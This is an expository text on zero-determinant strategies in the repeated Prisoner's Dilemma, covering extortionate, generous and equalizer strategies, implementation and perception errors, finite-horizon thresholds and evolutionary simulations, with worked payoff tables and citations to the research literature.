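*Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2012), a commentary on Press and Dyson's paper, considered lines through the mutual-cooperation point, a case Press and Dyson had not discussed. A generous ZD strategy has κ = R, and its user X bears the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation. With χ = 2 and the standard payoffs, the relation is 3 − s_X = 2(3 − s_Y).

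After the four outcomes, (S_X − 3) − 2(S_Y − 3) equals 0, −7, 8 and 2. Dividing by 8, the smallest divisor that works, gives p̃ = (0, −7/8, 1, 1/4), so X's strategy is

(1, 1/8, 1, 1/4).

Like a GTFT player, X always cooperates after Y cooperates. But it forgives a defection with probability 1/4 if it also defected in that round, and 1/8 if it cooperated.

If Y always defects, X cooperates in 2/9 of the rounds. X then earns 0.78 per round and Y earns 1.89, which are 2.22 and 1.11 less than they would earn from mutual cooperation. If Y instead defects only after mutual cooperation, X earns 2.57 and Y earns 2.78, which are 0.43 and 0.22 less. Y lowers X's payoff in both cases, but also lowers its own.

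On any upward-sloping line through the mutual-cooperation point, X has to bear at least half of the loss. A relation such as 3 − s_X = ½(3 − s_Y) would make Y's loss twice X's, but it would require a negative probability of cooperating after DD. In extortion, where the upward-sloping line passes through the mutual-defection point, X instead has to take at least half of the surplus.

A player can also enforce lines between these two. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, show that any χ above 1 can be combined with any κ from P to R. (Their χ is the reciprocal of the one used here, so 3 here is 1/3 in their paper.) Two players using the same such strategy earn κ each, so two extortioners earn only P each, while two generous players earn R each.

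### Setting the other player's score

An equalizer strategy makes Y's payoff independent of what Y does. With the standard payoffs, X can fix Y's payoff at 2 by setting p̃ = −(S_Y − 2)/3, which gives the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds and Y earns 2/3 × 3 = 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds and Y earns 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2. X earns 3.67 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

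X can set Y's payoff to any value from P to R, but to no other, because Y can secure at least P by always defecting and gets at most R if it always cooperates. X cannot fix its own payoff, because it gets at most P against a player who always defects and at least R against one who always cooperates, and R is greater than P.

Maarten Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had derived equalizers in 1997, but Press and Dyson were unaware of earlier work on such strategies. Press and Dyson also suggested that X could slowly change the level at which it fixes Y's score, and so reward Y for any behaviour X likes, even behaviour unrelated to the game. For example, X could make Y's score depend on an arbitrary pattern in Y's last thousand moves.

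The table compares these strategies with GTFT under the standard payoffs. Each pair of numbers gives X's long-run payoff followed by Y's.

| X's strategy | Vector | Relation enforced | Y always cooperates | Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | s_X = s_Y | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1) | 3.73, 1.91 | 1.00, 1.00 |
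| Generous ZD, χ = 2 | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 3 − s_X = 2(3 − s_Y) | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.78, 1.89 |
| Equalizer | (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | s_Y = 2 | 3.67, 2.00 | 0.75, 2.00 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | none | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.67, 2.33 |

### Is generous tit-for-tat a zero-determinant strategy?

Whether GTFT enforces a linear relation between the players' payoffs depends on the game's payoff values. With the standard values, it does not enforce one for any q strictly between 0 and 1. When q = 1/3, for example, the GTFT player, X, gets 2.33 less than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 against a constant defector, and the defector, Y, gets 0.67 less. If Y instead alternates between D and C, X gets 0.83 less than 3 and Y gets 3. No line through the mutual-cooperation point contains both results.

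For any reactive strategy, p̃ = (p − 1, q − 1, p, q), so the CC and DD entries sum to p + q − 1, as do the CD and DC entries. If the strategy is also zero-determinant, the first sum equals (α + β)(R + P) + 2γ and the second equals (α + β)(T + S) + 2γ. The two sums are equal, so either R + P = T + S or α + β = 0.

With the standard payoffs, R + P = 4 and T + S = 5, so α + β must be 0. The entries after CC and DD then both equal γ. Since p − 1 cannot be positive and q cannot be negative, γ must be 0, so p = 1 and q = 0. Tit-for-tat is therefore the only reactive strategy whose p̃ has the required form in this game. A player who ignores Y's moves still keeps the payoffs on a line, because both payoffs then depend only on how often Y cooperates. For example, if X always defects, s_X − 1 = −4(s_Y − 1). *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (2022) derives the same condition on the payoffs,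 R + P = T + S, which economists call equal gains from switching.

The donation game always meets this condition, since both sums equal b − c. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) proves that every reactive strategy is a ZD strategy there. For GTFT, we can read the relation off a simple account of what each defection costs. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defection by Y saves Y 1 and costs X 3. X then retaliates with probability 1 − q, which saves X 1 and costs Y 3. On average, each defection by Y therefore costs

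- X: 3 − (1 − q) = 2 + q
- Y: 3(1 − q) − 1 = 2 − 3q.

The ratio of these losses is the same no matter how often or in what pattern Y defects, so the two players' payoffs lie on a line with χ = (2 + q)/(2 − 3q).

| Generosity q | X's loss per defection by Y | Y's loss per defection | Relation enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2 | 2 | s_X = s_Y |
| 1/3 | 7/3 | 1 | 2 − s_X = 7/3 × (2 − s_Y) |
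| 2/3 | 8/3 | 0 | s_Y = 2 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 3 | −1 | 2 − s_X = −3(2 − s_Y) |

At q = 1/3, GTFT is a generous ZD strategy, and X loses 7/3 times as much as Y. X bears more of the loss as it becomes more forgiving, until at q = 2/3, the greatest safe generosity from the previous section, Y loses nothing by defecting. GTFT is then an equalizer, so Y has no reason to prefer either cooperation or defection. To give Y an incentive to cooperate, X must keep q below 2/3.

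When q is above 2/3, Y gains from every defection, but the payoffs still lie on a line. A player who always defects also enforces a line, s_X = −3s_Y, because each time Y cooperates, Y loses 1 and X gains 3. Enforcing a linear relation therefore does not by itself show that a player has power over the opponent. The point the line goes through and whether it slopes up or down also matter.

The same argument works if X responds late. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) extends ZD strategies to players who remember several rounds, and shows that a player who copies the other's move from two or more rounds back still enforces equal payoffs. Being more generous than tit-for-tat, however, requires randomness. Yi and colleagues found that tit-for-tat is the only deterministic generous ZD strategy in the donation game, if we count χ = 1 as generous and exclude a player who always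 repeats its own last move.

### What enforcement leaves to the opponent

X's strategy fixes a line on which the two players' payoffs must fall, and Y's play determines where on that line they land. Depending on what Y does, X can earn from 1 to 3.73 under the extortionate strategy above, from 0.78 to 3 under the generous strategy, and from 0.75 to 3.67 under the equalizer. A strategy that gives X three times Y's surplus gives X no surplus if Y's is zero. Against a tit-for-tat player, who enforces equal payoffs, an extortioner earns 1, because the mutual defection payoff is the only point on both lines.

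Extortion gives X a high payoff only if Y responds to the incentive, and whether an adapting opponent responds depends on how it learns. The relation between the payoffs is exact only if the game never ends and X makes no errors.

Enforcing a payoff relation also does not guarantee an equilibrium. With χ = 3, if Y gives in to X's extortion and always cooperates, X earns 3.73 but could earn 5 by always defecting, so extortion is not X's best reply to the cooperation it produces. Two extortioners are not in equilibrium either, because each earns 1 and could earn 1.91 by always cooperating instead.

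Two equalizers are in equilibrium only because neither player's choice affects its own payoff. Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both understand ZD strategies could agree to set each other's score to R. Neither would gain by defecting, and each could punish the other for doing so. Two generous ZD players who open with cooperation have a stronger reason not to deviate, because each loses by departing from mutual cooperation.

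Some economists were less impressed by ZD strategies than mathematicians were, because the folk theorem already implied that a player can induce a rational opponent to accept an unequal division by threatening to defect forever otherwise. Hilbe and colleagues reply that such a threat works only if the opponent wants to maximize its payoff, whereas a ZD strategy fixes the relation between the two payoffs whatever the opponent's motives. That is a real difference, but X still needs an opponent who cares about its own payoff in order to get a high payoff from that relation.

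### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues sort strategies by what they guarantee against every opponent. A player with a **partner strategy** is never the first to defect, and whenever it earns less than R, so does its opponent. The opponent can therefore earn at least R only if both players earn R. A player with a **competitive strategy** never earns less than its opponent.

Akin had earlier called partner strategies "good", in the setting without discounting. For a memory-one player who always cooperates after mutual cooperation, he proved that a strategy is good exactly when

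(T − R)p₃ < (R − S)(1 − p₂) and (T − R)p₄ < (R − P)(1 − p₂).

For GTFT with the standard payoffs, these conditions become q < 1/3 and q < 1/2, the same two limits that determined the greatest safe generosity. The strict inequality matters because at exactly q = 1/3, an opponent who alternates between D and C earns 3, as much as from mutual cooperation, but X's payoff falls to 2.17. No opponent can get more than R, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but the strategy is not good because Y can lower X's payoff without lowering its own. Win-stay, lose-shift is also borderline with these payoffs, since a constant defector earns exactly 3 against it.

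Two opponents are enough to test whether such a strategy is good. One always defects, and the other defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise. If both opponents earn less than R, no opponent can repeatedly defect after mutual cooperation and still earn R, however it times its defections. The generous vector (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) is good because the two opponents earn 1.89 and 2.78 against it.

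Good strategies need not be generous. A "Grim" player, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Against an opponent who defects once and then cooperates forever, it keeps defecting and earns 5 per round while the opponent earns 0. According to Hilbe and colleagues, generous ZD strategies are exactly the ZD partner strategies that never earn more than the opponent.

In the long-run game, a memory-one strategy is competitive when p₄ = 0 and p₂ + p₃ is at most 1. The extortionate vector meets both conditions and the generous one meets neither. Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament modelled on Axelrod's that included both types. By Shulman's account, an extortioner with χ = 2 won more matches than any other strategy except the constant defector, but only the constant defector scored fewer points in total. A generous ZD strategy with χ = 2 scored the most points,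 but it led GTFT by only about one percentage point, which is too little in a single tournament to show that it is better.

A competitive strategy never lets its user fall behind an opponent. To guarantee this, a memory-one player X must set p₄, the probability of cooperating after mutual defection, to 0. If p₄ is positive, X will repeatedly cooperate with a constant defector, getting S each time while the defector gets T. The defector never gives X a chance to recover the difference, so X earns less. But two players who both set p₄ to 0 can never leave mutual defection once they reach it, unless one of them makes a mistake. Generosity after mutual defection helps two willing players restart cooperation, but it also benefits a constant defector.

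Tit-for-tat is both a partner strategy and a competitive one, because equal payoffs satisfy both definitions, but it cannot repair a breakdown in cooperation by itself. Players with longer memories can make forgiveness depend on how the breakdown began, as a player of tit-for-tat with anti-tit-for-tat does. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search of deterministic strategies that remember three rounds. The search found that a tiny fraction are "friendly rivals", meaning both partner and competitive strategies. One of them, CAPRI, can be written as five rules.

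## What happens to the enforced relation when players err or the game may end?

Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and let X play GTFT with q = 1/3. Without errors, X enforces 2 − s_X = 7/3 × (2 − s_Y). Now suppose that X carries out the wrong move 5% of the time. It then cooperates with probability 0.95 after Y's C and 0.05 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.35 after Y's D. If Y cooperates in a share x of the rounds, X cooperates in 0.95x + 0.35(1 − x) = 0.35 + 0.6x of them. Each player earns three times the other's cooperation rate minus its own, so

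- s_Y = 3(0.35 + 0.6x) − x = 1.05 + 0.8x
- s_X = 3x − (0.35 + 0.6x) = 2.4x − 0.35.

Eliminating x gives s_X = 3s_Y − 3.5. The payoffs still lie on a line, but its slope has risen from 7/3 to 3. The line now passes through the point where both players earn 1.75, which is what two players using X's strategy earn against each other. If Y always cooperates without error, X earns 2.05 and Y earns 1.85, so the generous player earns slightly more than its partner. If Y always defects, Y earns 1.05 and X loses 0.35.

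The relation between the players' payoffs remains linear under errors because T + S = R + P in the donation game. A player's payoff in each round is then the sum of two amounts, one set by its own move and one by the other player's. Average payoffs therefore depend only on the two cooperation rates, and a reactive player's rate is a linear function of its opponent's. Errors change the cooperation probabilities p and q, but the strategy remains reactive.

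With the standard payoffs, T + S and R + P differ, so it also matters how often the players cooperate in the same round. Here is what happens when a tit-for-tat player with a 5% implementation error meets three opponents:

| Y's behaviour | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.10 | 2.85 |
| Always defects | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Alternates C and D | 2.48 | 2.48 |

The line through the first two results pairs a payoff of 2.48 for Y with 2.61 for X, but X's payoff was also 2.48. Errors have therefore broken the linear relation.

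### Planning for one's own mistakes

With the standard payoffs, X can still enforce a linear relation between the players' scores if it allows for its errors in advance. Its chances of cooperating after each of the four outcomes, with errors included, must satisfy the ZD equation. If X's error rate is e, none of these chances can be below e or above 1 − e.

Errors rule out exact extortion and exact generosity. An extortioner must never cooperate after mutual defection, and a generous ZD player must always cooperate after mutual cooperation. A player who errs can guarantee neither, so an upward-sloping line must cross the equal-payoff diagonal between P and R. At a 5% error rate, a line with χ = 3 cannot cross below 1.325, and a line with χ = 2 cannot cross above 2.6. The table shows strategies that reach these limits, along with an equalizer.

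| X's strategy | Probabilities X aims for | Relation enforced | Y always cooperates (X, Y) | Y always defects (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-extortionate, χ = 3 | (10/13, 0, 0.60, 0) | s_X − 1.325 = 3(s_Y − 1.325) | 3.61, 2.09 | 0.95, 1.20 |
| Near-generous, χ = 2 | (1, 1/36, 1, 1/6) | 2.6 − s_X = 2(2.6 − s_Y) | 3.10, 2.85 | 0.82, 1.71 |
| Equalizer | (7/9, 2/9, 1/2, 2/9) | s_Y = 2 | 3.67, 2.00 | 0.75, 2.00 |

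The extortioner can now fall behind, since a constant defector earns 1.20 to its 0.95. The generous player has to lower its intended probabilities of forgiving from 1/8 and 1/4 to 1/36 and 1/6, because the old ones would no longer enforce a linear relation between the payoffs. The equalizer can still fix Y's payoff at 2, but the range of values it can choose from shrinks from 1–3 to 1.2–2.85. Y can always get at least 1.2 by defecting, because X cooperates by mistake in at least 5% of rounds.

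### Misreading the other player

Perception errors, in which players misread each other's moves, cause similar trouble, but Hao, Rong and Zhou showed in 2015 that ZD strategies can still exist under them. In *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019), Mamiya and Ichinose extended this work by proving that the only memory-one strategies that can enforce a linear relationship between the players' payoffs are ZD strategies and unconditional ones, which cooperate with the same probability after every outcome.

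In their model, each player sees a private signal of the other's move, which is sometimes wrong, and the player's payoff depends on its own move and this signal. A player who cooperates and misreads the other's C as D receives S instead of R, so its payoff doesn't reveal the mistake. The figures below use the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, whose payoffs are twice those in their examples. With 10% misreading, mutual cooperation pays 1.7 on average instead of 2, and mutual defection pays 0.3 instead of 0.

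A player who misreads some moves in effect blends two of its own probabilities after each outcome. X enforces a line if these blended probabilities satisfy the ZD equation for the average payoffs. Blending pulls X's responses to C and D closer together, which limits how strongly it can react. For an equalizer, the conditions imply these limits:

| Share of moves misread | Lowest payoff X can set for Y | Highest payoff X can set for Y |
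|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 1.58 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 1.07 |

Above about 21%, no equalizer exists, although the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the error rate reaches a third.

Hao and his co-authors distinguished two kinds of extortion. Under "dominant" extortion, X earns more than Y except at mutual defection. Under "contingent" extortion, any gain for Y brings X a larger one, but X can earn less than Y when both earn little. They proved that only the contingent kind survives perception errors. In one of Mamiya and Ichinose's examples, an extortioner with χ = 15 misreads 10% of moves. The payoff relation it enforces gives both players equal payoffs at 0.5, which is above the 0.3 from mutual defection. Against a constant defector, the extortioner earns only 0.22, while the defector earns about 0.48.

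Exact generosity fails for a related reason. A player who sometimes misreads C as D can be certain of cooperating after mutual cooperation only if it cooperates whichever signal it sees. It could then never retaliate against a partner who exploits it.

Tit-for-tat still enforces a linear relation between the players' payoffs in this game, but it no longer makes them equal. With 10% misreading, the relation is s_X − 1 = 1.74(s_Y − 1), where s_X is the tit-for-tat player's payoff and s_Y is the opponent's. The tit-for-tat player earns 1.80 against an unconditional cooperator, who earns 1.46, and 0.20 against a constant defector, who earns 0.54. In games with most other payoffs, tit-for-tat no longer enforces a linear relation.

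### When any round may be the last

In a game that continues with probability λ after each round, early rounds count for more than later ones, and X's opening move affects the result.

Akin's cancellation argument still works with a small change. Let p₀ be X's probability of cooperating in the first round. In place of each of its four probabilities p, we use

λp + (1 − λ)p₀,

and then subtract 1 after CC and CD, as before. The average of the resulting four numbers, with each round weighted by the chance of reaching it, is exactly zero. X therefore enforces a line if these numbers have the ZD form.

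A generous ZD strategy must open with cooperation, because it needs λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₀ = 1 after mutual cooperation, which is possible only if p₁ and p₀ both equal 1. An extortionate strategy must open with defection, because it needs λp₄ + (1 − λ)p₀ = 0 after mutual defection. An equalizer can open either way, but its opening move affects the level at which it fixes Y's payoff.

The new expression also shows how the effect of errors is related to that of a possible ending. A player with a 5% implementation error behaves as if it tossed a coin in 10% of rounds and followed its plan in the rest. At λ = 0.9, the opening move has the same 10% weight in the calculation as the coin. The probabilities (10/13, 0, 0.60, 0) and (1, 1/36, 1, 1/6) from the table of error-prone strategies therefore also enforce lines at λ = 0.9 without errors. Unlike the coin, the opening move is under X's control, and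 with the right opening the first strategy is exactly extortionate and the second exactly generous.

How long must the game be? Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found that extortionate and generous ZD strategies exist only if

λ > max{(T − R)/(T − P), (P − S)/(R − S)}.

Equalizers have the same threshold, but they also exist when λ equals it. The threshold is 1/2 with the standard payoffs and 1/3 in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Just above the threshold, only very steep lines are possible. The smallest possible χ is the same for extortion and generosity, and it falls towards 1 as the game gets longer. This minimum is (3 − λ)/(4λ − 2) with the standard payoffs and (3 − λ)/(3λ − 1) in the donation game.

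| λ | Average number of rounds | Smallest χ, standard payoffs | Smallest χ, donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | none | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.83 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

As games get shorter, the relations closest to an equal split are therefore the first that a player can no longer enforce. With the standard payoffs and λ = 0.6, a generous ZD player can enforce only relations in which it bears at least six times as much of any loss as its partner.

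### What any strategy can enforce

These thresholds come from memory-one strategies, so they leave open whether a player with a longer memory could do better. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) settled this question in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* by examining which relations a player can enforce when any strategy is allowed.

Write B = αS_X + βS_Y + γ for the amount by which a single round departs from the relation X wants. X can enforce an average of zero, for some λ up to and including the infinite game, exactly when it has

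- a way to play one round that makes the expected B at least zero whatever Y does, and
- a way to play one round that makes the expected B at most zero whatever Y does.

Either action can be a single move or a random choice between moves. For extortion with χ = 3 and the standard payoffs, B is negative when X cooperates (−4 after CC, −13 after CD) and zero or positive when X defects (7 after DC, 0 after DD). X can therefore push B in either direction, so the relation is enforceable.

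X also needs enough time to correct past departures, because a correction comes a round later and the game may have ended by then. Let H₊ and L₊ be the highest and lowest values of B when X pushes it up, and H₋ and L₋ the highest and lowest when X pushes it down. Then λ must be at least as large as both

(H₊ − L₊)/(H₊ − H₋) and (H₋ − L₋)/(L₊ − L₋).

In the extortion example, these are 7/11 and 9/13, so λ must be at least 9/13 (about 0.69), which means an average of at least 3.25 rounds. In general, X should use the pair of plays that gives the lowest minimum λ. Plain cooperation and defection are the best pair for any upward-sloping line in the prisoner's dilemma, but random choices do better in some other games. In one made-up game, they lower the minimum λ from 3/4 to 2/3.

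The rule is simpler in the donation game, where the minimum λ is the most that Y's move can change B divided by the most that X's move can change B. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is (3 + χ)/(1 + 3χ). Enforcing a GTFT-like relation with χ = 7/3 therefore requires λ of at least 2/3, and enforcing equal payoffs (χ = 1) requires λ = 1.

This is why tit-for-tat equalizes payoffs only over an infinite horizon. With the standard payoffs, defecting against a cooperator puts Y ahead by 5. X can win back at most 5 in a later round, and at λ = 0.9 there is a 10% chance that the game ends before the next round. A constant defector stays 5 points ahead for the rest of the match, which amounts to 0.5 per round when the average match lasts ten rounds. In an infinite game, a 5-point lead averages to zero per round. No other strategy avoids the problem, because Dimou and McAvoy prove that such a symmetric relation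 is enforceable either in games of every length, even a single round, or only in infinite games.

Longer memory adds no power because X needs to track only one number, the expected departure from the relation that the rest of the game must still make up for. X can calculate this number from Y's moves and the probabilities X itself used, without checking how its random choices turned out. X uses one play when the departure is largest in one direction, another when it is largest in the other direction, and a mixture of the two for anything in between.

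The probability X used last round therefore records the debt before that round, and Y's last move shows how the debt changed. So a player who remembers only its own last probability and Y's last move can enforce any enforceable relation, however complicated the original strategy. In the donation game, the player needs to remember only Y's last move, so a reactive strategy is enough.

### Payoffs that the other player keeps hidden

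So far, X has known what each pair of moves is worth to Y. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, drop this assumption. In their model, a player has a move and an internal value, each of which can be cooperative or not. A player loses one amount for cooperating while it values defection and another for defecting while it values cooperation. The other player sees the move but not the value.

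Liu and colleagues prove that no ZD strategy exists when these costs are present. If both players cooperate, Y may receive either R or R minus a hidden cost. X cannot observe which, so it has to respond the same way in both cases and cannot correct the difference.

X may still be able to enforce an inequality, such as keeping Y's payoff below a given value or earning more than Y. The paper shows that strategies that do this exist under certain conditions, including a large enough difference between the two internal costs. It calls them positive or negative determinant strategies and describes them as better at controlling payoffs than ZD strategies. That is debatable, because payoffs are bounded, so every strategy satisfies some inequality of this kind, and the inequality's value depends on how tight it is. An inequality also doesn't tie Y's gains to X's, and extortion and generosity both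 rely on that tie to influence an opponent who wants to earn more.

### From expected payoffs to a single match

In the infinite game, long-run average payoffs may not exist. Suppose Y plays against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating and defecting in alternating blocks, each three times as long as the last. Both players' running averages then keep swinging between about 1.5 and 2.5, so it is unclear what "equal long-run payoffs" means.

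Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives a guarantee that doesn't need these averages. The expected departures from the enforced relation, added up over any number of rounds, never exceed a fixed bound. For tit-for-tat with the standard payoffs, the two players' expected totals never differ by more than 5 points. For the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), Y's expected total after n rounds is always within 3 points of 2n. Y's expected average is therefore between 1.7 and 2.3 over 10 rounds, and between 1.97 and 2.03 over 100.

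The bound also depends on the scale factor φ, so X has a reason to choose it carefully. For extortion with χ = 3, the total of (S_X − 1) − 3(S_Y − 1) can drift by up to 26 points if X uses φ = 1/26, as Press and Dyson did, but by at most 13 if X uses φ = 1/13.

All of these guarantees concern expected payoffs, which average over X's random choices and, in a discounted game, over the length of the match. Payoffs in a single short match can be quite different. Suppose the same equalizer opens with cooperation two thirds of the time and meets an unconditional cooperator. In each round, Y gets 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2 per round. But in about 18% of ten-round matches, its average is below 1.5 or above 2.5. Over 100 rounds, the average falls outside that range in fewer than one match in a thousand.

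An uncertain ending adds to the variation in payoffs. At λ = 0.9, a generous ZD player with χ = 2 has an expected payoff of 0.78 per round against a constant defector, who expects 1.89. But one match in ten ends after the opening round, in which the generous player gets 0 and the defector gets 5. An opponent who judges from a few short matches may therefore conclude that defection pays, even though the generous player's strategy makes cooperation more profitable on average.

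## Which of these strategies survive when successful ones are copied?

An extortionate strategy need not spread when players copy whoever earns most, even though an extortioner never earns less than its opponent. Copying depends on a player's average payoff against everyone it meets, and a strategy that spreads meets itself more often. Two extortioners who meet earn only P each.

### Winning the match and losing the population

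The table shows what each row strategy earns per round against each column strategy under the standard payoffs. The extortioner (χ = 3) and the generous ZD player (χ = 2) are the ones constructed earlier.

| | Extortionate | Generous ZD | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortionate** | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| **Generous ZD** | 1.40 | 3.00 | 0.78 |
| **Always defect** | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.00 |

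When an extortioner meets a generous player, each enforces its own line, and the lines cross where the extortioner earns 2.20 and the generous player 1.40. But the generous player earns more than an extortioner would against the same opponent. Against an extortioner, it earns 1.40 rather than 1.00, and against a generous player, it earns 3.00 rather than 2.20. The generous strategy therefore has the higher average payoff in any mixture of the two, and in a large population it replaces extortion.

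The result can be different in a small group. Against each of the N − 1 extortioners, a lone generous player earns 0.40 more than the payoff for mutual defection. Each extortioner earns three times that surplus, but only from the generous player. The generous player is therefore ahead only if N − 1 is more than 3, so the group must have at least five players.

Extortioners and defectors earn the same against each other and against themselves, so in a population of only these two types, their shares change by chance alone. Generous players earn less than defectors when rare, and can spread among them only after reaching a sixth of the population. Extortioners help generous players get started, because if extortioners have drifted above about 36% of a large population of defectors, even a single generous player earns more than either other type.

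### What happened in evolving populations

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, mainly studied an equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent, including a copy of itself, to 2 with the standard payoffs. It beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each. Both strategies earn 2 against an equalizer, so win-stay, lose-shift does better overall because it earns more against win-stay, lose-shift players. Under the replicator equation, the equalizer went extinct from every starting mixture they tried. A simulation of 1,024 agents, which reproduced in proportion to their payoffs against eight random opponents, had the same result.

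Mutation weakens ZD strategies further, because their probabilities must satisfy an exact equation and most small changes break it. Adami and Hintze started populations with only the equalizer and let each probability mutate 1% of the time. The average strategy across 40 runs evolved into a forgiving cooperator, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42). Without mutation, the equalizer would have narrowly beaten this cooperator, because the equalizer earns 2.125 against it and the cooperator earns 2.11 against itself.

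If equalizers could recognise and cooperate with each other, they would earn 3 when they played each other and could replace constant defectors from any starting share above 20%. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to counteract the recognition.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) simulated imitation with occasional mutation in the donation game. When only constant defection and win-stay, lose-shift were available, populations could stay stuck in defection for a long time. Adding either extortion or tit-for-tat helped them escape, because either can spread among defectors by chance, after which win-stay, lose-shift replaces it. Extortioners made cooperation more common, although they were never the most common type themselves.

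In a second set of simulations, mutants could use any memory-one strategy, and each mutant either took over or disappeared before the next one arrived. Only very small populations spent more time near extortionate strategies than they would have without selection. With the parameters used, the limit was ten players. The reason is the same as in the group of five above. Hilbe and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift always earns more than an extortioner in a mixed population of more than 1 + χ players.

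These simulations measured ZD strategies as a class, and as a class they did badly in large populations. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked at the generous ones separately. They started populations of 100 with extortionate strategies and allowed mutation only to other ZD strategies. Over 1,000 runs, the average population moved from lines through mutual defection to lines through mutual cooperation. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, the population spent more than 100 times as long near a particular set of generous ZD strategies as chance would predict. (This does not mean that it was usually there. The set takes up so little of the space of strategies that 100 times the chance share could still be a small part of the total.)

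| | Game | Population | Selection | Mutation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adami and Hintze | Standard payoffs | 1,024 | Reproduction in proportion to payoff | None, or 1% per probability | Equalizer loses to win-stay, lose-shift, and mutates into a forgiving cooperator |
| Hilbe and colleagues | Donation game | Varied from very small to large | Imitation, several strengths | Rare | Extortion lasts only in small populations; win-stay, lose-shift does best in larger ones |
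| Stewart and Plotkin | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 100 in the main simulations | Imitation, strength 1; weak selection in the proofs | Rare | Extortion gives way to generous ZD strategies |

In all three studies, extortion does not last in a large single population. Their findings about ZD strategies appear to conflict mostly because the studies examined different ones. Adami and Hintze tested equalizers and extortioners, whose users do poorly with each other, while two generous players earn R. Hilbe and colleagues say that generous ZD strategies do as well as win-stay, lose-shift. Stewart and Plotkin found that win-stay, lose-shift is also strongly favoured, although they constructed a strategy that can replace it.

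### How generous can a resident population be?

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no single mutant has a better chance of taking over the population than it would by luck alone, which is 1/N in a population of N. They prove that a ZD strategy is robust against every possible opponent, whatever its memory, if it is generous and

χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

(Their χ is the reciprocal of the one used here.) The limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 as the population grows.

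The 2 arises because, when payoffs affect copying only weakly, a mutant's chances in a large population depend on how well it does when mutants are a third of all players. Suppose a mutant earns ℓ less than R against a generous resident, who then earns χℓ less than R. Even if mutants cooperate perfectly with each other, they lose 2ℓ/3 on average, because they meet residents two thirds of the time. Residents meet mutants one third of the time, so they lose χℓ/3, which is no more than the mutants lose if χ is at most 2.

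This is much stricter than the limit on generosity needed to deter a payoff-maximizing opponent from defecting. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, GTFT enforces χ = (2 + q)/(2 − 3q), so it is robust among 100 players only if q is at most about 0.28. An opponent lowers its own payoff by defecting whenever q is below 2/3. But when q is above 0.28, mutants that defect can spread because their defections can lower the residents' payoffs by much more than their own.

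A robust strategy can still be replaced by chance, so unconditional cooperators can drift into a generous population. Mistakes make this replacement more likely. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014), in *The Art of War*, simulated imitation in the donation game with occasional mistaken moves, and tested one of Stewart and Plotkin's robust strategies. A single unconditional cooperator took over a population of these players about 21 times as often as a neutral mutant would. A single defector took over a population of unconditional cooperators about 59 times as often as a neutral mutant would. The generous players were safe from direct replacement by defectors, but defectors could take over once unconditional cooperators had replaced the generous players.

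Lee and colleagues also designed a player that uses its first ten rounds with each opponent to estimate the opponent's four probabilities from its moves and check whether the opponent seems to be using the same method. It always cooperates with its own kind. With others, it chooses whatever gives its own kind the largest average lead, so it may cooperate with generous residents while it is rare and defect against them once it is common. In the simulations with errors, it took over the robust generous population about 16 times as often as a neutral mutant would, and none of the six strategies it faced replaced it.

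As Lee and colleagues point out, this does not contradict Stewart and Plotkin's proof, because the proof assumes weak selection, no errors and payoffs that stay the same as the population changes. But a player that can recognise and count its own kind does not have a fixed ℓ, since it can set ℓ to zero while it is rare and raise it later.

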